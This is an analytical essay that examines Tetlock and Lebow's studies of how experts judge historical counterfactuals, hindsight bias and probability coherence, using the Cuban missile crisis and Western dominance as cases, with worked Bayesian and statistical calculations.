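The experts who were wrong may not have been making excuses when they said that things could easily have gone the other way. An expert who gave the collapse of Soviet communism a 20 percent chance, and has since learned only that it happened, should say exactly that, because calling the collapse inevitable would be hindsight bias. By the same reasoning, an expert who had thought collapse very likely should say that survival was never close. The gap between 7.0 and 4.1 could therefore mean that the two groups still disagreed about the Soviet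 Union in much the way they had before, and it can't show which group was nearer the truth.

A failed forecast should reduce confidence in the theory behind it. Yet the experts who had been wrong were about as confident in their understanding as those who had been right, averaging 6.5 compared with 6.8. If these figures cover all 93 specialists, and half of them were wrong, the same assumption about the spread of ratings gives this gap a margin of error of roughly 0.8 points either way. The true gap could then be as large as 1.1 points, but is unlikely to be much larger.

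This still doesn't show how much anyone's confidence changed. The experts who were wrong might have started out more confident than their colleagues and then dropped to about the same level. Ruling that out requires knowing what each expert believed beforehand and how strongly the outcome counted against that belief.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, supplies the second figure. Take an expert who is 60 percent sure of a theory. If the theory is right, some event has an 80 percent chance of happening by a given date, and if it is wrong, the chance is 40 percent. The date passes and nothing happens. The expert's new confidence should be:

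0.6 × 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.12 / 0.36 = 33 percent

Tetlock made calculations of this kind for his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, using the odds that experts had put on the possible outcomes. According to Collins's notes on the book, foxes who had been surprised by a result moved about 59 percent of the prescribed amount, and hedgehogs about 19 percent. In the example, the prescribed fall is 27 points, so a typical fox would end up at 44 percent and a typical hedgehog at 55. Collins adds that in some exercises hedgehogs became surer of their view after the outcome had counted against it.

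These figures are better evidence of bias than the gap between 7.0 and 4.1 because they are measured against the experts' own earlier statements, so an expert can't object that the researcher misjudged how much the theory implied. Experts can still say that their original odds were careless, and some probably were, since few political experts are used to putting numbers on such things. But carelessness alone would make people overreact about as often as they underreact, and it would not explain why hedgehogs did so much worse than foxes.

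### Near misses that threaten a theory and near misses that rescue it

In the surveys on covering laws, experts rejected close calls that threatened their theories, but after a failed forecast they accepted close calls that protected their theories. So the same experts might seem to believe that small accidents change history only when believing it helps their theories.

There are two reasons to be careful with this contrast. Tetlock found its two halves in separate studies of different events, so the averages don't establish that any one person did both. It would also be consistent for one person to do both. Someone who thinks an accident was unlikely to bring down the Soviet state in 1950, because the state was strong, should also think a slightly better organized coup would likely have saved it in 1991.

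The expert treats success and failure inconsistently. In the example above, by the expert's own estimates, the event had a 64 percent chance of happening (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it had happened, confidence in the theory should have risen from 60 to 75 percent. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the rise to 75 and the fall to 33 average out at 60. Under Bayes' rule, this average always equals the starting confidence. That makes sense, because an expert who expects to be more confident next year, whatever happens, should be more confident now.

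An expert who takes credit for successes but explains away failures breaks this rule. The expert's confidence rises to 75 percent if the event happens and stays at 60 if it doesn't, so it averages about 70 percent. The expert can expect to become surer of the theory just by making forecasts, even if the theory is false.

### When a defense is reasonable

*Forecasting tournaments* (2014) discusses two common defenses of failed forecasts, that the event almost happened and that it will happen eventually. The second, called the "off-on-timing" defense, resembles the second-order counterfactuals that experts use about the past, because in both the expert claims that history has only temporarily left its expected course.

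"It almost happened" is a fair reply if there is evidence of closeness that doesn't depend on the theory, as there was in Quebec. It is also fair to point out that an event with a 90 percent chance will fail to happen one time in ten, but this excuse becomes less believable with repeated use. If an expert gives ten unrelated events a 90 percent chance each and five of them fail to happen, either the expert has had bad luck of a kind that comes about once in 600 tries or the forecasts were too confident. That remains true even if the expert can accurately describe how close each of the five came to happening.

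The timing defense is reasonable when a theory implies that something will happen but not exactly when. A quiet decade doesn't refute a seismologist who expects a major earthquake on a particular fault. But an expert's confidence in a theory should still fall as time passes without the predicted event. If secession within five years is 70 percent likely under the theory and 20 percent likely under the rival view, five years without secession should reduce an expert's confidence in the theory from 60 percent to 36 percent. The expert can keep predicting secession, but with less confidence each time the deadline is pushed back.

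Other defenses depend on how the expert worded the forecast. Many forecasts in the later studies of *Theory-Driven Reasoning* were conditional, in the form "if this happens, that will follow", so an expert can say that the condition was never met. This is a sound defense when the condition was specific, such as a named candidate winning an election, but a poor one when it was "all else equal", which *Forecasting tournaments* notes is never satisfied outside a laboratory. The word "might" also makes a forecast hard to refute, because it can mean a probability as low as 10 percent or as high as 90, depending on the context.

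A simple way to test any of these defenses is to ask whether the expert would have raised the same point if the forecast had succeeded. If the Communist Party had kept power, would the forecasters who expected that have said that a coup had almost failed, or that all else had not been equal? Most people would just have claimed the credit. But nobody can observe what they would have said, so it is better to settle in advance how a forecast will be judged.

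In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) propose that opposing schools of thought negotiate bets on questions that divide them, with their reputations at stake. Each side would say beforehand how likely an outcome is if its own view is right and how likely if its rival's is. Those estimates would determine how much everyone should revise their beliefs afterward.

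To encourage the losers to honor the bets, they also suggest scorecards inspired by the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Lakatos thought scientists could legitimately protect the core of a theory by adjusting the assumptions around it, provided that the adjustments led to new predictions and some of these came true. By that standard, "the coup almost succeeded" could be the start of a respectable argument, but it only explains the failure away unless the expert can add what else must be true if the plotters came close. The expert might claim, for instance, that more army units were ready to obey the plotters than anyone knew at the time, and then look for evidence in the records.

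### Partisans and what might have been

Epstude, Effron and Roese (2022), in *Polarized imagination*, later looked for similar behavior among the American public in four studies with a total of 1,186 Democrats and Republicans. Earlier research had found that people generally prefer to imagine how things could have gone better. In most of the new studies, partisans instead produced and endorsed counterfactuals in whichever direction suited their politics. After a bad year under a president, for example, supporters would think about how much worse it could have been, while opponents would think about how much better.

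Choosing which alternatives to talk about is a looser kind of bias than the one Tetlock looked for. Almost any bad year could have gone better or worse, and no rule requires people to spend equal time on each possibility. A Democrat and a Republican could agree on the probability of every alternative and still prefer to talk about different ones. Tetlock's experts disagreed about whether a given change would have had a given result, so at least one side was wrong.

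The public studies also dealt more with blame than with causes. *Motivated counterfactual thinking and moral inconsistency*, a 2024 review by Effron and colleagues, cites Tetlock's 1998 paper for the point that people are free to imagine alternatives that fit their existing beliefs. It then argues that they use this freedom to justify the moral judgments they prefer. One experiment it describes is closer to a study of how people prepare excuses than of how they defend a theory of history. White undergraduates who expected to appear racist exaggerated how many opportunities they had previously had to behave worse than they did.

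Unlike the surveys of experts, some of these experiments varied whether people thought about alternatives at all. Daniel Effron (2018) found that Americans were more willing to excuse a politician's falsehood after considering how it could have been true, and the effect was larger when the falsehood suited their own side. In three studies with 1,342 people, Helgason and Effron's *From Critical to Hypocritical* (2022) found that counterfactual thinking led people to judge media criticism of politicians they supported as more hypocritical, which increased the disagreement between the parties. Presumably, because nobody can check, it is easy to feel sure that a newspaper would have criticized the other side less harshly.

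It would be risky to use these results to interpret the studies of experts. Most members of the public know few details of a political episode, so facts constrain their party loyalty less than they constrain a specialist's theory. But specialists also know more facts that they could use to defend a theory, and they have published opinions to protect. The experiments on the public didn't compare the two groups, so they can't show which of these differences matters more.

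The final study by Epstude and colleagues comes closest to the "almost right" defense. People generally blame someone more the closer that person came to causing harm. This effect was stronger among partisans who opposed the leader in question than among those who supported the leader. Loyalty is the obvious explanation, but prior belief could also explain the difference, as in the calculation about the memorandum. People who already think a leader reckless have some reason to see a near disaster as typical of that leader, while people who think the leader careful have some reason to attribute it to bad luck. To separate loyalty from prior belief, a researcher would have to describe an unfamiliar politician, give everyone the same record of past decisions, and vary only the party.

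## Showing experts other endings to the Cuban missile crisis

In the first experiment in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow tested whether experts would judge the Cuban missile crisis differently if they were first made to think about how else it might have ended. A survey cannot show whether this kind of prompting changes experts' judgments.

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. The U.S. State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962* describes what followed as the closest the two superpowers came to nuclear conflict. President Kennedy announced a naval quarantine of the island on 22 October. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said publicly that he would remove the missiles. Kennedy had promised not to invade Cuba, and his brother Robert had privately told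 the Soviet ambassador that the United States would also remove its missiles from Turkey.

The experiment had 76 specialists in three groups. Thirty judged the crisis without any prompts. Another 23 first considered three what-ifs, each describing a way the crisis could have turned violent. The remaining 23 considered the same three and nine more, which gave reasons to find the first three believable.

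Everyone then drew an inevitability curve for the peaceful ending and an impossibility curve for all the more violent endings combined, covering the fourteen days from 16 to 29 October. The crisis was over by the last date, so the peace curve ends at 100 percent and the war curve at zero. An expert who thinks the superpowers never came close to fighting would keep the peace curve high throughout, while one who thinks they were lucky would keep it low until the final weekend. Some experts drew the peace curve first and others the war curve.

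One of the three routes began with the loss of an American U-2 spy plane, and officials really did have to decide how to respond to such a loss. The JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* for 23 October record that Kennedy approved a plan. If hostile fire had clearly hit a U-2, he would expect a recommendation to retaliate immediately against the missile site most likely responsible.

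On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed the pilot. That afternoon General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, urged an air attack on the missile site the next day, according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee*. Kennedy put off the decision. By nine that evening, according to the library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee*, he was saying that the United States should destroy the antiaircraft sites if its planes were fired on again the next day, once he knew how the United Nations' talks with the Soviets had gone. Khrushchev's announcement came the following morning.

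An expert would find it hard to deny that the United States could have struck the site, but could more easily doubt that general fighting would have followed, though some of the people in charge feared it might. In the U.S. State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27*, Air Force chief Curtis LeMay favors a full-scale attack on Cuba within two days but opposes hitting a single site, because he thinks that would invite retaliation for very little gain.

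### What considering the routes changed

Experts who had considered how the crisis could have turned violent thought peace was less certain than unprompted experts did, and thought violence remained possible until later in the crisis. The shift came mainly from experts with a low need for closure.

This is better evidence about cause than the surveys, because the researchers decided who saw the prompts, so the experts' views of the crisis can't have led them to read the what-ifs. The prompts probably didn't teach the experts much, since specialists in this subject know about the U-2. More likely, considering the routes to other endings changed how much weight they gave to what they already knew.

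The difference between experts with high and low need for closure fits the earlier surveys, but it is the least certain part of the result because it depends on comparing small subgroups. If about half of each group scored high, there would be roughly 15 unprompted and 23 prompted experts of each type, and the effect of the prompts on the two types would have to differ by more than nine-tenths of a standard deviation to be statistically significant. An analysis that used everyone's exact scores could detect somewhat smaller differences, but the experiment is still too small to establish that the prompts had no effect on experts with a high need for closure.

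Lebow (2010) ran experiments and surveys with policymakers and scholars. He wrote that they resist the idea that politics is contingent, yet their estimates of how contingent it is are easy to manipulate. If reading three what-ifs can change a specialist's estimate of how close the world came to war, the unprompted estimate can't have been very settled.

### Three what-ifs and twelve

The two prompted groups did not differ in how certain they judged peace to be, although one considered only the three routes and the other considered nine extra what-ifs as well.

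To test whether added detail makes a story more convincing, it is more useful to compare the experts given twelve what-ifs with those given three than with the unprompted group. The three what-ifs reminded experts of separate routes to war, and the nine additional ones gave them more reasons to believe in those routes. The added detail made no detectable difference.

The plan of 23 October let the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, decide on retaliation if the president was unavailable and the evidence was very clear. To invent an example of a supporting what-if, one could add to the U-2 route that Kennedy was out of reach when the news came and McNamara ordered the strike. An expert who had forgotten the plan's provision might then reasonably think a strike more likely. Even so, the version with McNamara must be less likely than a strike overall, because it is only one way a strike could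 have happened.

Tetlock and Lebow attribute the missing difference to fatigue, and they may be right. The task called for 28 estimates, two for each date, and the third group had to work through twelve what-ifs first. Tired people might skim the last few what-ifs, or produce much the same curve as they would have after three.

Still, fatigue is an explanation found after the result, and it deserves the same test as the experts' own excuses for failed forecasts. People might not have suggested it if the longer list had moved the experts further. Fatigue should also produce effects such as flatter curves or more repeated numbers in the group with the longer task. A follow-up could keep the effort equal by giving the other group nine questions about an irrelevant topic, such as the history of Cuban agriculture.

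Something other than tiredness may explain the result. The three routes may already have brought to mind everything the specialists found relevant, including much of what was in the nine what-ifs. Some of the extra what-ifs may have been unconvincing and made the routes look contrived. Or the what-ifs may have reminded the specialists how many things had to go wrong together.

The groups were also too small to rule out a useful effect. With 23 people in each, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 0.6 standard deviations either way. If the standard deviation of experts' average estimates were 20 percentage points, the margin would be about 12 points, and an experiment of this size would miss a true effect of 10 points more often than it detected one.

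So the experiment doesn't show whether more supporting steps can raise judged likelihood further. Anyone who cites it as proof that detail makes stories persuasive is relying on the difference between no routes and three. Laboratory studies that vary the detail within a single story are a better guide to that question.

### Asking about peace first or war first

The other main finding came from the order of the questions. When the same person judged both peace and war, the two probabilities for a given date added up to about 1.04 on average, which looks close to the required 1.

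The sums are much further from 1 when the answers are grouped by whether experts gave them first or second. The first answers (peace from the experts who began with peace, and war from those who began with war) added up to 1.19. The second answers added up to 0.90.

The following figures are made up, except that I chose them to reproduce those totals.

| Order of questions | Peace | War | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
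| Peace first | 72% | 33% | 105% |
| War first | 57% | 47% | 104% |

The first answers, 72% and 47%, add up to 119%, or 1.19. The second answers, 33% and 57%, add up to 90%, or 0.90. The four percentages have the same total whether they are paired by person or by order. So if equal numbers of people answered in each order, the average sum for one person must be midway between 1.19 and 0.90, apart from rounding. The reassuring average of 1.04 therefore combines first answers that add up to more than 1 with second answers that add up to less.

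The two totals, 1.19 and 0.90, differ by 0.29 across two judgments, so experts rated an outcome about 14.5 percentage points more likely on average when they judged it first. This average doesn't depend on the separate figures for peace and war.

The most likely explanation is that people correct their second answer to fit their first. Someone who has just put peace at 72 percent knows that war can't be 47 percent, even if they would have said 47 had the question about war come first. If nobody had corrected at all, the second answers would have summed to about 1.19, as the first answers did. If everyone had simply subtracted their first answer from 1, the second answers would have summed to 2 − 1.19, or 0.81. They actually summed to 0.90, about three-quarters of the way from no correction to full correction.

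Experts could also reach this result without subtracting. After spending several minutes thinking of reasons for peace, they may still have those reasons in mind when asked about war, and so judge it less likely. A long break between the two curves would help distinguish these explanations, since people should forget the reasons sooner than they forget a number.

Chance is another possible explanation, because the first answers came from different people. If the experts who began with peace were more optimistic than the rest, the first answers would sum to more than 1 and the second answers to less than 1, even if everyone were perfectly consistent. The two groups would have to differ in optimism by about 14.5 points. If 38 experts answered in each order and their estimates had a standard deviation of 20 points, random assignment would produce a gap that large about once in 500 tries. With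 a standard deviation of 30 points, it would do so about once in 25. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but it can't be ruled out.

The total of 1.19 is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of support theory, in which the probabilities of two hypotheses judged against each other always sum to 1. It makes more sense if experts discount whichever outcome the question doesn't focus on, as in Koehler and colleagues' model. Suppose the evidence for peace and for war is equally strong, but experts give the outcome they aren't asked about only 68 percent of its proper weight. Each outcome then gets a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.68), or about 0.595, when it is the focus, and the two first answers sum to 1.19.

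### Politeness, one-sided prompts and a wrong date

Experts might lower their estimates of peace out of politeness after reading three routes to war that the researchers evidently found interesting. Those with a low need for closure might do so more readily, since they like to entertain other people's ideas. That would produce the main result without experts really changing their minds. Politeness explains the order effect less well, because asking about peace before war gives experts little hint of the answer the researchers want.

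All the what-ifs also pointed toward violence, though the record would have supported some that pointed toward peace. According to U.S. State Department notes, Taylor told the other chiefs on 27 October that Kennedy was "seized with the idea" of trading the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba. One could ask experts to suppose that Khrushchev had held out for a public trade and that Kennedy had accepted it. If prompts like this made peace seem more certain, the experiment would have shown that experts lean toward whatever they have just considered. If only the what-ifs about violence had an effect, that would suggest experts had been neglecting the danger.

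The direction of the prompts also matches a view that Lebow, one of the researchers, has since defended. *Facing Nuclear War* (Lebow and coauthors, 2023) argues that careful counterfactual analysis reveals higher risks of runaway escalation than people generally assume. If that is right, the prompted experts may have moved closer to the truth, but the shift in their answers is not evidence for that view.

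Only 26 percent of the specialists invited took part, which implies that about 290 were invited. As in the surveys, specialists who dislike counterfactuals may have stayed away, so the prompts might have less effect on specialists in general. The low response rate doesn't by itself explain the differences between the groups, since they all came from the same pool of volunteers.

More strangely, the prompt about the U-2 dates its loss to 20 October. The plane was lost on 27 October, according to both the JFK Library record of that afternoon's meeting and the U.S. State Department chronology. The prompt also refers to a standing order to retaliate, but Kennedy approved that plan only on 23 October. A smaller error in the instructions dates Kennedy's reply to Khrushchev to 29 October. The White House released it on the afternoon of the 28th, according to the UMBC Center for History Education's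 *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*.

The one-week error matters because on 20 October Kennedy had not yet told the public about the missiles or announced the quarantine. An attack on an antiaircraft site then would have started a different crisis. Specialists who noticed the mistake may have mentally corrected the date, or they may have taken the prompts less seriously, which would weaken the effect. Those who accepted the wrong date might have seen too much danger in the first week and too little in the second. The mistake can't explain why three what-ifs worked as well as twelve, since both groups read the same prompt, but it is a reason to distrust comparisons of the prompted and unprompted curves on particular days.

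## Dividing the alternatives into parts raises their total probability

In their second experiment, Tetlock and Lebow asked 30 specialists to judge the peaceful ending of the missile crisis and, as a single class, all the more violent endings. Another 34 specialists judged the violent endings in six separate parts. Neither group got ready-made stories about how the crisis could have turned violent.

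The six parts combine how far the fighting would have spread with how bad it would have been. It could have stayed local or spread outside the Caribbean, and it could have caused fewer than 100 deaths, more than 100 with conventional weapons only, or more than 100 with nuclear weapons. The parts do not overlap, and they cover every violent ending except one with exactly 100 deaths. By the rule of extensionality, an expert's six probabilities should add up to the probability that expert would give to violence as a whole.

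It is easy to break this rule without noticing. Take an invented expert who is judging how things stood on 24 October, two days after Kennedy announced the quarantine. When the question treats violence as one class, the expert puts it at 25 percent and peace at 75. When the question divides violence into parts, the same expert gives these answers:

| Severity | Fighting stays local | Fighting spreads |
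|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 deaths | 14% | 5% |
| More than 100 deaths, conventional weapons | 10% | 8% |
| More than 100 deaths, nuclear weapons | 4% | 9% |

Each figure is well below 25 percent, but the six add up to 50 percent, and if the expert leaves peace at 75, the total is 125. Six answers that agreed with the original 25 percent would average a little over 4 percent, and these average a little over 8. An answer that is about four points too high is hard to notice on any one question, but making that error on all six doubles the total probability the expert gives to violence. Support theory predicts an error in this direction, though a reluctance to write down very small numbers could have the same effect.

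### How far the sums rose

The third experiment used the same method on a much longer stretch of history. Twenty-seven world historians judged all the alternatives to Western dominance as one class, and 36 judged them in parts. In both experiments Tetlock and Lebow added each expert's probability for the actual outcome to the probabilities for the alternatives. A consistent expert's total would be 1.00.

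| Subject | Need for closure | Alternatives judged as one class | Alternatives judged in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile crisis | Low | 1.12 | 1.38 |
| Missile crisis | High | 1.04 | 1.18 |
| Western dominance | Low | 1.09 | 1.41 |
| Western dominance | High | 1.03 | 1.21 |

Dividing the alternatives raised the sum in every row, by between 14 and 32 percentage points. The two subjects have little in common, since one lasted two weeks and the other many centuries, so the effect probably doesn't depend on anything peculiar to October 1962. Chance would produce differences this large about one time in 100 or less, if individual experts' sums had a standard deviation of 0.3 (a wide spread) and half of each group had a low need for closure.

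The difference between the two kinds of expert is much less certain. In the missile-crisis experiment, dividing the alternatives raised the sums of experts with a low need for closure by 12 points more than those of their colleagues. In the experiment on Western dominance, it raised them by 14 points more. With the same assumed spread, each figure has a margin of error of about 30 points either way, because it depends on four subgroups of 13 to 18 people. The difference is somewhat more credible because the pattern appeared twice and the same kind of expert also changed their judgments more in the first experiment.

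Some of the rise may have happened because dividing the violent endings made it harder for experts to check their own arithmetic. In the first experiment, experts seemed to correct their second answer to fit their first, and the first answers alone added up to 1.19. That correction only required subtracting one number from 100, whereas an expert who has divided violence into six parts has to add six numbers for each date and compare the total with a seventh. The experts with a high need for closure reached 1.18 and 1.21 when they judged the alternatives in parts, close to the uncorrected 1.19. Losing the chance to correct their answers might therefore explain the whole rise for them, but it is less plausible as a full explanation of the totals of 1.38 and 1.41.

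The missile-crisis result is also relevant to Tetlock and Lebow's suggestion that fatigue explains why twelve what-ifs had no more effect than three. If the specialists who judged violence in parts did so for all fourteen days, they had to supply 98 estimates, compared with 28 in the first experiment. Yet the longer task had a large effect. Fatigue may still have influenced their estimates, because a tired person who writes 5 or 10 percent in box after box will also end up with a high total.

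A small part of the excess may not be an error. The crisis that people call peaceful included the death of a U-2 pilot, so "local fighting with fewer than 100 deaths" comes close to describing what happened. Tetlock and Lebow meant endings more violent than the real one. An expert who missed this might have counted something like the real ending twice, once as peace and once as minor violence, and the two probabilities could then correctly add up to more than 1. A question about all violent endings together could be misunderstood in the same way, but it draws less attention to small clashes.

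### Calling an outcome inevitable while alternatives remain

The historians also contradicted themselves. They said that Western dominance was inevitable as of certain years, but that alternatives to it were still possible in those same years. If "inevitable" means a probability of 100 percent, the alternatives should have had a probability of zero.

One explanation is that people don't judge an outcome and its alternatives on a single scale. According to *Twisted pair* (Roese, 2004), an alternative that seems close comes readily to mind but doesn't necessarily make people less certain of the actual outcome. A historian struck by how far Chinese fleets sailed under the early Ming emperors could consider a Chinese overseas empire a real possibility without changing their estimate for the West.

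The historians may also have meant something more defensible, such as that another civilization could have dominated for a century or two before Europe overtook it. On this view, which is a second-order counterfactual, Western dominance could be inevitable in the long run while an alternative was still possible in the meantime. The two statements conflict only if they refer to the same date. A question such as "who dominated the world in 1900?" would remove the ambiguity. This defense is much weaker for the missile crisis, which was over within two weeks, and the experts' sums were off by about as much there.

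### Whether dividing the alternatives weakens the pull of theory

Tetlock and Lebow also compared how closely experts' judgments followed their theories. The correlation between theory and judgment was 0.61 among specialists who judged violence in the missile crisis as one class, and 0.27 among those who judged it in parts. In the experiment on Western dominance, the figures were 0.63 and 0.25. Theory therefore explained 37 and 40 percent of the variance in judgments in the two experiments when experts judged the alternatives together, but only 7 and 6 percent when they judged them in parts.

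These are large drops, but the groups were small. Anyone can check them with Fisher's test, which needs only the correlations and the number of people behind each. The test first converts each correlation r to a scale on which sampling error is about the same size for weak and strong correlations, using the function artanh (the inverse hyperbolic tangent). It then divides the difference by its standard error:

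z = (artanh r1 − artanh r2) / √(1/(n1 − 3) + 1/(n2 − 3))

For the missile crisis, this gives (0.709 − 0.277) / √(1/27 + 1/31), or about 1.6. For Western dominance, it gives (0.741 − 0.255) / √(1/24 + 1/33), or about 1.8. Both are below 1.96, the usual threshold for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, so neither drop is statistically significant alone. If dividing the alternatives made no difference, a change at least this large in either direction would appear about one time in ten for the missile crisis and one time in fourteen for Western dominance.

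The evidence is stronger when the two experiments are combined. Adding their z values and dividing by √2 gives about 2.4, a p-value of roughly 0.015. That is reasonable support for a real drop, provided the experiments used different people, but it provides little information about the drop's size.

A correlation can fall for two reasons. Believers and doubters may have moved closer together, as one would hope if theories had been stopping experts from thinking about alternatives. Alternatively, their average answers may have stayed just as far apart while individual answers became more scattered. Adding six estimates could easily increase the scatter, since some people habitually write 2 percent where others write 10. For scatter to explain the whole drop, the standard deviation of the answers would have to be about 2.3 times as large among experts who judged the parts in the missile-crisis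 experiment (0.61 / 0.27), and about 2.5 times as large for Western dominance. Scatter seems unlikely to explain the whole drop, but it might well explain some of it. Comparing the average answers of believers and doubters in each group, in percentage points, would separate the two explanations better than comparing correlations.

Even a real convergence wouldn't necessarily be an improvement. In the earlier example about the fall of Paris, two historians correctly gave German domination chances of 15 and 50 percent because they differed over the balance of power. If dividing German domination into six kinds led both to say 60 percent, their answers would no longer depend on the theory, but neither historian would have learned anything about whether it was true. The weaker correlation is an improvement only to the extent that experts had been relying too heavily on their theories.

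### Using one bias against another

Tetlock and Lebow gave a reason to divide the alternatives even though doing so makes probabilities inconsistent. Hindsight bias leads people to give too little probability to alternatives to what happened, and dividing those alternatives raises it, so the second error may correct the first. This doesn't apply to judgments about the future, because the outcome isn't known yet and dividing the possibilities only adds an error.

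Hindsight bias can be large enough to need correcting. In 1988 Tetlock asked experts how likely the Soviet Communist Party was to lose its monopoly on power within five years. In 1992 and 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, he asked them what they had said. On average they recalled a figure 31 percentage points higher than the one they had given, according to Tetlock's account, quoted in the *Independent* article *I Thought Sunak Would Be PM. Here's What I Got Wrong*. But he was testing their memory of their own forecasts, and most people who now study the missile crisis never made a forecast about it, so their bias could be larger or smaller.

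But two errors in opposite directions cancel only if they are the same size. Suppose the evidence available on 24 October 1962 justified a 40 percent chance of violence, and that dividing violence into six parts doubles the probability an expert would otherwise give it.

| Expert's estimate for violence as one class | Error | Estimate after dividing | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 points too low | 20% | 20 points too low |
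| 25% | 15 points too low | 50% | 10 points too high |
| 35% | 5 points too low | 70% | 30 points too high |

In this invented example, the exercise partly corrects the estimates of the experts with the most hindsight bias, but makes those of the expert who had hardly any much worse. The doubling also depends partly on how many parts the researcher chooses. Support theory implies that twelve parts would usually produce a higher total than six, but the number of parts has no effect on how biased the experts were to begin with. A researcher could match the number of parts to the bias only by already knowing its size, and then the exercise would be unnecessary.

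In both experiments, the sums rose more among experts with a low need for closure. Foxes tend to have a low need for closure, and according to Collins's notes on Tetlock's 2005 book, they were less prone to hindsight bias than hedgehogs. If both findings hold, dividing the alternatives has the most effect on the experts whose estimates of the past were already the least distorted.

It is also unclear how much the exercise lowers the inflated estimate for the actual outcome. An expert who gives violence a higher probability after judging it in parts should lower the probability of peace so that the two sum to 1. The sums of 1.38 and 1.41 show that many experts didn't lower it enough, and some may not have lowered it at all. The invented expert ends the exercise giving violence a 50 percent chance and peace still 75 percent.

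Imagining alternatives can even make hindsight bias worse. Considering other explanations is the remedy that psychologists have recommended most often, and Roese and Vohs (2012) include it in their review of the bias. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker tested it in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002) on students who read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. The second of their two experiments had 79 students. Some weren't told who won. The rest were told that either the British or the Gurkhas had won, and then listed no thoughts, two thoughts or ten about how the other side could have won. Finally, the students said how likely they would have thought the reported result if they hadn't known it.

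Students who didn't know the result gave it an average probability of 48 percent. Those who knew it and listed no thoughts gave 58 percent, which is ordinary hindsight bias. Students who listed two thoughts about how the war could have gone differently gave 54 percent, too small a change to be reliable. Those asked to list ten gave 68 percent, doubling the bias from about 10 points to about 20. They listed nearly nine on average and found the task hard. Sanna and colleagues think the students took this difficulty as a sign that the war couldn't have gone differently in many ways.

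*Debiasing the hindsight bias* gives their explanation some support. It describes similar studies of a college football game and the 2000 US presidential election, in which listing twelve ways that events could have turned out differently again increased the bias. When people attributed the difficulty of listing them to how little they knew about the subject, the bias did not increase, and the trend was toward a decrease.

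This doesn't contradict Tetlock and Lebow's results, because their experts didn't have to think of the alternatives themselves. The researchers had already listed the kinds of violent ending, and assigning a probability to "local, conventional, more than 100 deaths" is much easier than thinking of a tenth reason why the Gurkhas might have won. But an ordinary historian who wants to guard against hindsight has to draw up the list alone. Difficulty in thinking of alternatives may also mislead a specialist more than a student, since someone who has studied the missile crisis for thirty years can't easily blame the difficulty on a lack of knowledge.

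Tetlock and Lebow's argument about the future assumes that forecasters, unlike people looking back, don't start out biased toward one outcome, but many probably do. A hedgehog whose theory implies that a government will fall next year has that outcome in mind almost as firmly as someone who knows that it fell, and may neglect the alternatives for much the same reason. Dividing those alternatives into parts could then make the forecast more accurate, at least if the forecaster was too sure at the start. It could equally mislead a fox, and Econlib (2006) describes Tetlock's trial of scenario exercises as an exception to the foxes' usual advantage.

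### Openness, coherence and choosing which number to change

Tetlock and Lebow saw a trade-off in these results. Experts who readily consider other possibilities are less likely to treat the past as inevitable, but when they consider those possibilities one at a time, their probabilities no longer add up to 100%. Experts who prefer firm answers are more consistent, partly because they give less weight to each new possibility.

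Bets make the cost of inconsistency easy to see. If seven tickets had been sold during the crisis, one for peace and one for each kind of violent ending, each paying $100 if its ending came about, exactly one would have paid. An expert whose probabilities summed to 1.38, and who paid what each ticket seemed to be worth, would have spent $138 to collect $100, a certain loss of $38. An expert with a sum of 1.04 would have lost $4.

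A lower sum doesn't make an expert a better judge of the crisis. An expert could give peace 99 percent and violence 1 percent, or the reverse, and be perfectly coherent either way. Coherence is also easy for anyone who refuses to take alternatives seriously, since a person who writes zero in five of the six boxes has only one number left to add. So the lower sums of experts with a high need for closure could reflect more careful reasoning, or just a greater willingness to rule things out.

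The trade-off may also be less of a dilemma than it sounds. If a computer had displayed a running total, most of the experts would presumably have noticed that their seven estimates added up to 138 percent and changed something. But the total wouldn't have shown them which estimates to change, because the excess is the same whichever estimate caused it. The invented expert who put peace at 75 percent and violence at 50 could restore coherence by cutting violence to 25, by cutting peace to 50, or by scaling both down in proportion, to 60 and 40. As with the invented estimates of war after Sarajevo, the right repair depends on whether the separate questions reminded the expert of neglected possibilities or led the expert to exaggerate each one, and the expert may not know which.

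The result of scaling depends on which outcomes the researcher divided. These experiments divided only the alternatives. A researcher could also have divided the peaceful endings of the missile crisis, for example into a public trade of the missiles in Turkey, a private one, a Soviet retreat with nothing in return, and a long standoff that faded. If the expert's estimates for those came to 120 percent, against 50 for the six kinds of violence, scaling would give about 71 percent for peace and 29 for violence, close to the 75 and 25 that the expert started with. The move to 60 and 40 would then have come mostly from dividing only the violent endings. An experiment that divided the peaceful endings for some experts, the violent ones for others, and both for a third group would show how much of the effect remains when both sides are divided.

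Tetlock and Lebow advised alternating between using a theory to explain why events went as they did and imagining how they could have gone differently. *Predicting The Past* recommends a similar habit, called dialectical bootstrapping, in which historians make an initial judgment and then work out why it might be wrong, perhaps by adopting a rival's assumptions. This advice seems sensible, if limited. An expert who has given both 25 and 50 percent for the same event at least knows that the estimate is unreliable, which asking only one question would not have shown.

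But alternating leaves the expert with two numbers and no rule for combining them. Averaging 25 and 50 percent gives 37.5 percent. Averages of many people's independent estimates tend to be more accurate than a typical individual's estimate, but one person's two estimates aren't independent, since they come from the same reading and memory. If both were too low, their average would be too low as well.

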